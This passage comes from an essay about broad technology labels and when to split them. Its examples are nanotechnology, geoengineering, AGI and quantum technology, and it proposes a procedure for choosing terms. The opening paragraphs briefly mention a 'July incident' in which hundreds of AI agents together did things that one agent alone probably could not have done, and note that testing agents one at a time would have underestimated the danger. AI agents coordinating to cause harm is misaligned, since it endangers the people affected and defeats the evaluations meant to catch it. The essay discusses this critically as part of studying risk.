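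If she is right, setting a separate threshold for each hazard can make a model seem safer than it is. A model might fall just below the limits for hacking and persuasion, yet be very good at talking an employee into handing over a password. The July incident gives some support to a narrower version of her point. Hundreds of agents together did things that one probably could not have done alone, so testing one agent at a time would have underestimated the danger.

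There is much less direct evidence for Kasirzadeh's larger scenario. She shows how harms could reinforce one another, but societies also respond to harm. Banks tighten their checks after a wave of fraud, and people who have seen a few fabricated videos may become better at spotting them. It is also hard to know what would count as evidence against the theory, because almost any social problem involving AI could be a small step towards collapse. Researchers could test it more easily one link at a time, for example by measuring whether people who have seen many fabricated videos are less likely to follow a genuine emergency warning.

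That research would still need separate names for the harms, since nobody can measure how two things interact without telling them apart. Her argument does rule out using the categories to dismiss loan-scoring software as irrelevant to catastrophe on the grounds that it has no goals. Unfair scoring on a large scale could help destroy people's trust in institutions. But the danger would come from how lenders used the software, so a test for power-seeking would not find it.

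## More specific terms: methods, results and costs

The drafters of the EU AI Act avoided some mistakes by using narrower terms than "AI". People have tried to do the same for other broad labels by renaming the narrower programme, making the label plural, dividing it by mechanism, or dropping the word altogether. The results vary a good deal, and the broad term is sometimes the better choice.

### Renaming the narrower programme

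Drexler has renamed his programme several times. According to McCray's *The Once & Future Nano King*, Drexler called his subject "molecular engineering" in the late 1970s, and his 1981 paper doesn't contain the word "nanotechnology". From the early 1990s, when other researchers were using "nanotechnology" for their own work, he used "molecular manufacturing" for the core of his proposal, which was to make large products by controlling the position of reactive molecules.

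That was a fair description, but it didn't catch on outside his circle. Pat Gratton, a supporter who wrote to the Foresight Institute's website, complained that the press had ignored "molecular manufacturing" and similar terms, which he found long, broad and inaccurate. He feared the confusion would cause a boom and bust in funding, or lead people to underestimate the dangers of Drexler's machines. He proposed calling Drexler's programme "mechutechnology" and leaving "nanotechnology" to everyone else, but hardly anyone seems to have adopted his term.

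In October 2003 Drexler suggested "zettatechnology" in a background paper for the Royal Society's working group on nanotechnology. "Nano" refers to the size of the parts, and computer chips have parts of that size too. He wanted a name that referred to the number of separately designed parts in a large product, which he put at roughly a sextillion, or 10²¹. "Zetta" is the standard prefix for that number. A kilogram of carbon divided into that many parts would have about 50,000 atoms in each. At the time, fewer than a sextillion transistors had ever been made.

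"Zettatechnology" was a well-designed term. It contrasted with "nanotechnology", which Drexler accepted should follow general usage, and the two remained connected because he expected advanced nanotechnologies to lead eventually to zettatechnology. But it was one more unfamiliar word. The following year the working group dismissed the idea, still calling it "molecular manufacturing", and by 2013 Drexler himself had moved on to another term.

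In his 2013 book, *Radical Abundance*, Drexler used the term "atomically precise manufacturing" (APM). McCray reports that Drexler thought "nanotechnology" had become too political and too vague, partly because of his own writings. McCray considers the new term much more precise because it excludes, for example, research on whether nanoparticles poison fish. The word "manufacturing" also suggests industry and jobs. McCray sees the new name as part of Drexler's attempt to regain respectability, and says the underlying programme is essentially unchanged.

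"Atomically precise manufacturing" (APM) has done better as a term than "zettatechnology", which has kept its original meaning mainly because almost nobody uses it. In 2015, the term APM helped Open Philanthropy study proposed atomically precise factories without also having to cover nanoparticle products such as sunscreen. But semiconductor researchers now use the term for their own work too. Plain descriptive names are easy to adopt, so people also apply them to other things.

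### Adding an "s"

A much easier method is to say "nanotechnologies", as the European Commission and the British research councils do. Readers don't have to learn a new word, and the plural may prompt them to ask which technologies a claim is about.

The plural "nanotechnologies" doesn't specify which technologies are meant. In a passage reprinted by Rip and Voß, the British councils begin by saying that "nanotechnologies can revolutionize society". Within a paragraph they return to the singular, writing that "the field is maturing rapidly" and giving a single trillion-dollar forecast for products "incorporating nanotechnology". That forecast combines the technologies that the plural was supposed to separate.

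The councils planned to organise the research around separate problems, including energy and health care, which probably did more to keep the programmes apart than the plural "nanotechnologies" did. An experiment could test how much the plural matters by showing some readers the claim "nanotechnology is safe" and others "nanotechnologies are safe", then asking both groups about a particular product.

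### Dividing by mechanism

Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the Earth's climate to limit global warming. The proposals include fertilising the sea, painting roofs white and putting mirrors in space. The working group behind the Royal Society's *Geoengineering the climate* (2009) divided them into two classes:

- Carbon dioxide removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, for example with machines, plants or crushed rock.
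- Solar radiation management reflects a small part of the sun's light and heat back into space, for example from brighter clouds or from fine particles high in the atmosphere.

Carbon removal and reflecting sunlight are both meant to lower global temperatures, but the working group thought them "generally best considered separately". Carbon removal deals with the cause of the warming but would take many decades to have much effect. Reflecting sunlight would work within a few years and probably be fairly cheap. But it would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would keep becoming more acidic, and people might have to keep it up for centuries.

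The National Research Council's *Climate Intervention* (2015) went further and covered each class in a separate volume. The report predicted that decisions about carbon removal would depend mostly on cost, and decisions about reflecting sunlight mostly on risk. There was good evidence that reflecting sunlight would cool the planet. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere and lowered the average surface temperature by about 0.3°C for three years.

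The committee cited estimates that deliberately reflecting enough sunlight to offset the warming from carbon dioxide would cost no more than a tenth as much as removing fossil fuels from the world economy. One country could start alone, but if it later stopped suddenly, the warming it had offset would return quickly. The committee recommended investing in research to improve carbon removal, and said that nobody should yet reflect sunlight on a scale large enough to alter the climate. A single recommendation about "geoengineering" would have been wrong for either carbon removal or sunlight reflection.

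The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, dropped the broad term "geoengineering" in its 2018 report on warming of 1.5°C. It explained that it did so because the report considered the two classes of methods separately. In its fifth assessment, the IPCC had defined geoengineering as a broad set of methods that included some kinds of carbon removal but might not include others. C2G's *Emerging Technologies Terminology* quotes the IPCC's glossaries.

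The division caught on much better than Drexler's names, probably in part because respected bodies that had not proposed any of the technologies adopted it. It also gave both parts a name, whereas "APM" names one programme and leaves "nanotechnology" as vague as before.

Dividing the proposals into carbon removal and reflecting sunlight still leaves some awkward cases. Adding iron to the ocean is a form of carbon removal, because it makes plankton grow and take up carbon dioxide. But the National Research Council left it out of its comparison of the two classes because it raised too many problems, and warned that the comparison might not hold for every other proposal. Thinning high, wispy clouds fits neither class, because it would let more heat escape from the Earth without reflecting more sunlight, but the committee considered it alongside reflecting sunlight.

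For questions of governance, the Royal Society used a different test. It wanted proper international arrangements in place before anyone used a method whose activities or effects crossed national borders, apart from the removal of greenhouse gases itself. Putting this test together with the two classes gives four groups:

| | Effects mostly within one country | Effects across borders |
|---|---|---|
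| Carbon dioxide removal | Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air | Fertilising the open ocean |
| Solar radiation management | White roofs | Particles in the upper atmosphere |

A lawyer working on a treaty needs the columns, while a scientist estimating how soon temperatures would fall needs the rows.

Two American states group these technologies differently from the Royal Society's two classes. Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 banned releasing substances into the atmosphere in order to change the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. The bans cover particles in the upper atmosphere and cloud seeding, which people use to get more rain or snow from particular clouds. They don't cover white roofs or most carbon removal, since a capture machine takes something out of the air.

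According to C2G, academics and policymakers don't generally count such weather modification as geoengineering, because it is local and quickly reversible. The states have therefore kept carbon removal mostly separate but grouped sunlight reflection with a much older and more limited practice. A legislator may have good reasons to ban both, but evidence that a worldwide layer of particles would be dangerous is not a reason to ban seeding a cloud over a reservoir.

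### Doing without the word

Sometimes a new word is unnecessary. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to find out whether people disagree about the world or only about a word. In an example he borrows from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but he is never behind it. People who agree about all these movements can still argue about whether he "goes round" the squirrel.

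Chalmers's method has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word and its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that people still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, this means that if they settled the new sentence either way, reasonable people would also agree about the old one.
3. If there is such a sentence, discuss that instead. If there isn't, the dispute was probably only about the word.

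If the new sentence contains another doubtful word, ban that too.

Morris and Soane might stop disagreeing about the stain-resistant trousers if they avoided the word "nanotechnology". They could ask instead whether the chemicals really assemble themselves into precise structures on the cloth, which a laboratory could check. If they agreed on that, they would have nothing left to argue about. Drexler and Smalley would still disagree without the words "nanotechnology", "assembler" and "nanobot", because they dispute how many chemical reactions a machine can carry out reliably by holding molecules in place.

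For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests giving each side its own numbered version of the word. For example, AGI₁ could be a system that can attempt almost any task people can describe to it, and AGI₂ one that learns and reasons much better than a person after reading far less. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could then agree that GPT-6 Astra is AGI₁ and not AGI₂. They might still disagree about whether AGI₁ is enough to replace most office workers, which would be worth arguing about. Replacing "AGI" with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" would be less helpful, because people would only start arguing about the new term.

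The method has limits, most of which Chalmers points out. In a language with only one moral word, banning that word would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. He thinks this is rare in English and happens only with very basic concepts, and neither "nanotechnology" nor "AGI" seems to be one. More commonly, something may depend on the word itself, as in a law or a contract. Because payments depended on the meaning of "AGI", OpenAI and Microsoft couldn't simply set it aside and had to rewrite their agreement.

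The method also takes time and cooperation. It works well in a seminar, but a ministry still needs a name for its research programme.

### What broad terms are good for

Researchers on related problems often work in different departments, read different journals and have never met. A broad term gives them a reason to meet. McCray agrees with Richard Jones that nanotechnology is best seen as a sociological phenomenon, a way of organising research and connecting fields. Rip and Voß add that a promising label protects new interdisciplinary work that existing disciplines might not support.

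In one example, all seven British research councils planned to spend £486 million on an initiative on ageing. It would pay for new centres on subjects such as physical frailty, the ageing brain and quality of life. "Biogerontology" is a more exact term than "ageing", but it would not have covered much of the work on quality of life.

Broad terms also attract money and attention. Konrad and Böhle note in *Socio-technical futures and the governance of innovation processes* that promises about new technologies have persuaded researchers, companies and policymakers to invest, and have brought together people with very different politics. Such promises can also start a public debate about whether a technology is desirable. This debate matters for safety as well as funding, and far more people will come to a meeting about AI than to one about automated risk scoring.

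The promises are sometimes kept. According to Rip and Voß, "membrane science and technology" began in the 1970s as a promise that made room for research, and the research gradually produced useful results.

Perhaps the best argument for broad terms is that they help people notice connections. Someone who followed only research called "APM" would have missed the work on DNA and probe microscopes that might lead to APM. Strictly dividing AI into translation, programming and conversation would probably have made it harder to foresee that one language model could do all three.

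The two classes of geoengineering are also connected. The Royal Society thought that people should reflect sunlight on a large scale only for a limited period, while also cutting emissions or removing carbon. How long they would need to reflect sunlight depends on how fast carbon dioxide levels fall, so anyone planning to do it also needs to know about carbon removal.

The flexibility that makes a broad label useful also lets its supporters change what they promise. Konrad and Böhle summarise a study of "personalised medicine" in Finland between 2005 and 2015. The label stayed the same, but its focus shifted from better health services for citizens towards the economic prospects of health technology. A narrower term would have made the change easier to notice.

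### What splitting costs

Every new term may become one more name for the same thing. This problem is known as the jangle fallacy, and people who coin terms to avoid confusion are especially likely to cause it. C2G lists "solar geoengineering", "albedo modification", "radiation modification measures" and several other names for the class it calls "solar radiation modification". Even the M in SRM changed, from "management" in 2009 to "modification" by 2018. A student who searches for one name may miss research published under another.

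Experts who stop using a word can also stop reaching the people who still use it. According to C2G, people who believe in "chemtrails" (the theory that aircraft are already secretly spraying chemicals to change the climate) use "geoengineering" as a tag to find one another on social media. In a 2017 Harvard study cited by C2G, 10 per cent of Americans called the theory completely true. Conspiracy theories accounted for about 60 per cent of the discussion of geoengineering on social media over the previous decade. If scientists stop using the word, people who search for it will find even fewer scientists. C2G's policy is a sensible compromise. It normally names the specific technology, and when it has a reason to group several as "geoengineering", it says which ones it means.

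A new name can also help people escape criticism. C2G reports that some supporters of carbon removal want to call it "mitigation", the usual term for cutting emissions. They hope that people in climate policy who would avoid discussing geoengineering will then feel able to join in. Some people also call schemes to brighten Arctic ice "climate restoration".

We can judge a change like this by asking which of the old criticisms still apply under the new name. The fear that one country might dim the sun for everyone never applied to a machine that captures carbon dioxide, so the machine's supporters are right to want a name that avoids it. But people also worry that governments will do less to cut emissions if they expect technology to remove carbon dioxide later, and that criticism applies to carbon removal under any name.

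Drexler's change of name also helps only in part. It rightly separates the factory from grey goo, but it doesn't resolve Smalley's doubt about how many reactions would work.

### Near and far

It can also be too early to split a term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told TRT World that differences between definitions of AGI "didn't matter much" when it was still very far off. He compared getting closer to AGI with approaching a planet, when details of the terrain become visible and start to matter.

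Suppose that both Metaculus forecasts are right, and that "weakly general AI" arrives in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. From the start of 2007, the waits would have been about 22 and 26 years, a difference that hardly matters for most plans. From October 2026, they are about two and six years, and a government that plans for the wrong one could be badly unprepared. Regulators already have this difficulty. The computer scientist Pei Wang, also quoted by TRT World, called it "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI.

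Bostrom's point is a good defence of the people who used "AGI" loosely twenty years ago, but it works only if the things a term covers are about equally far in the future. "Nanotechnology" did not meet this condition almost from the start, because shops were selling coated trousers while the factory was decades away at best.

People also make commitments long before they reach the goal, as Microsoft did when it accepted the AGI clause in 2019. Anyone who puts a vague term in a contract or a law should at least agree on a date for defining it.

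### A procedure, tried on "quantum technology"

The choice of term depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw, so it helps to begin there:

1. Name the inference. Write down the evidence and the conclusion.
2. List the programmes that the label covers. Mark where the evidence comes from and which programme the conclusion is about.
3. Check whether the evidence transfers. The four tests of goal, method, evidence of feasibility and consequences can show where the programmes differ, but only differences that affect this conclusion matter.
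4. Choose the coarsest term that keeps the inference valid.

The last step prevents needless splitting of terms. A broader term reaches more people and makes more connections visible, so it is worth using whenever the argument still holds with it.

"Quantum technology", a good test case, covers devices that work by controlling delicate quantum effects, often in single atoms or particles of light. It has three main programmes. Quantum computing would solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers can. Quantum communication uses particles of light to share secret keys in a way that reveals eavesdroppers. Quantum sensing measures time, gravity or magnetic fields very precisely.

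Suppose a bank's adviser says that quantum technology is already on sale, so the encryption that protects the bank's payments will soon fail. The adviser's evidence comes from quantum communication and sensing. Companies have sold equipment for sharing quantum keys since the early 2000s, and GPS satellites carry atomic clocks. In 2022 researchers at the University of Birmingham reported finding a buried tunnel by using falling atoms to measure tiny differences in gravity. But the threat to encryption comes from quantum computing, specifically from running Peter Shor's 1994 method of factoring large numbers on a large quantum computer.

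Success with one quantum technology doesn't show that another will work. An excellent atomic clock, for example, is not evidence that anyone can keep a million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, working together. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that breaking a common form of encryption would take somewhat fewer than a million qubits running for under a week. Quantum computers at the time were far smaller.

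Replacing "quantum technology" with "quantum computing" isn't enough to fix the argument, because people have been able to use small quantum computers over the internet since 2016. The broadest term that works is something like "large, error-corrected quantum computers". In 2024 Google reported that errors became rarer as it used more qubits to protect each piece of information, an improvement that any large machine will need. This is a reason to take the threat seriously, but it doesn't show that the threat is close.

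The broad term is fine for some other inferences. A university might argue that quantum technology is growing, so it should train more physicists who can control and measure quantum systems. All three programmes need such people, and a graduate can move between them, so splitting the term would not improve the argument and would make the course harder to advertise.

The bank should also look carefully at products with "quantum" in the name. "Post-quantum cryptography" is software that runs on ordinary computers and uses mathematics chosen to resist attack by a quantum computer. It belongs to none of the three programmes, and its success isn't evidence that any of them works. But the bank may well need it, because a thief can copy encrypted records today and keep them until someone builds a machine that can read them. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first standards for such software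 in August 2024, so the bank can start replacing its encryption without knowing when that machine will be built.
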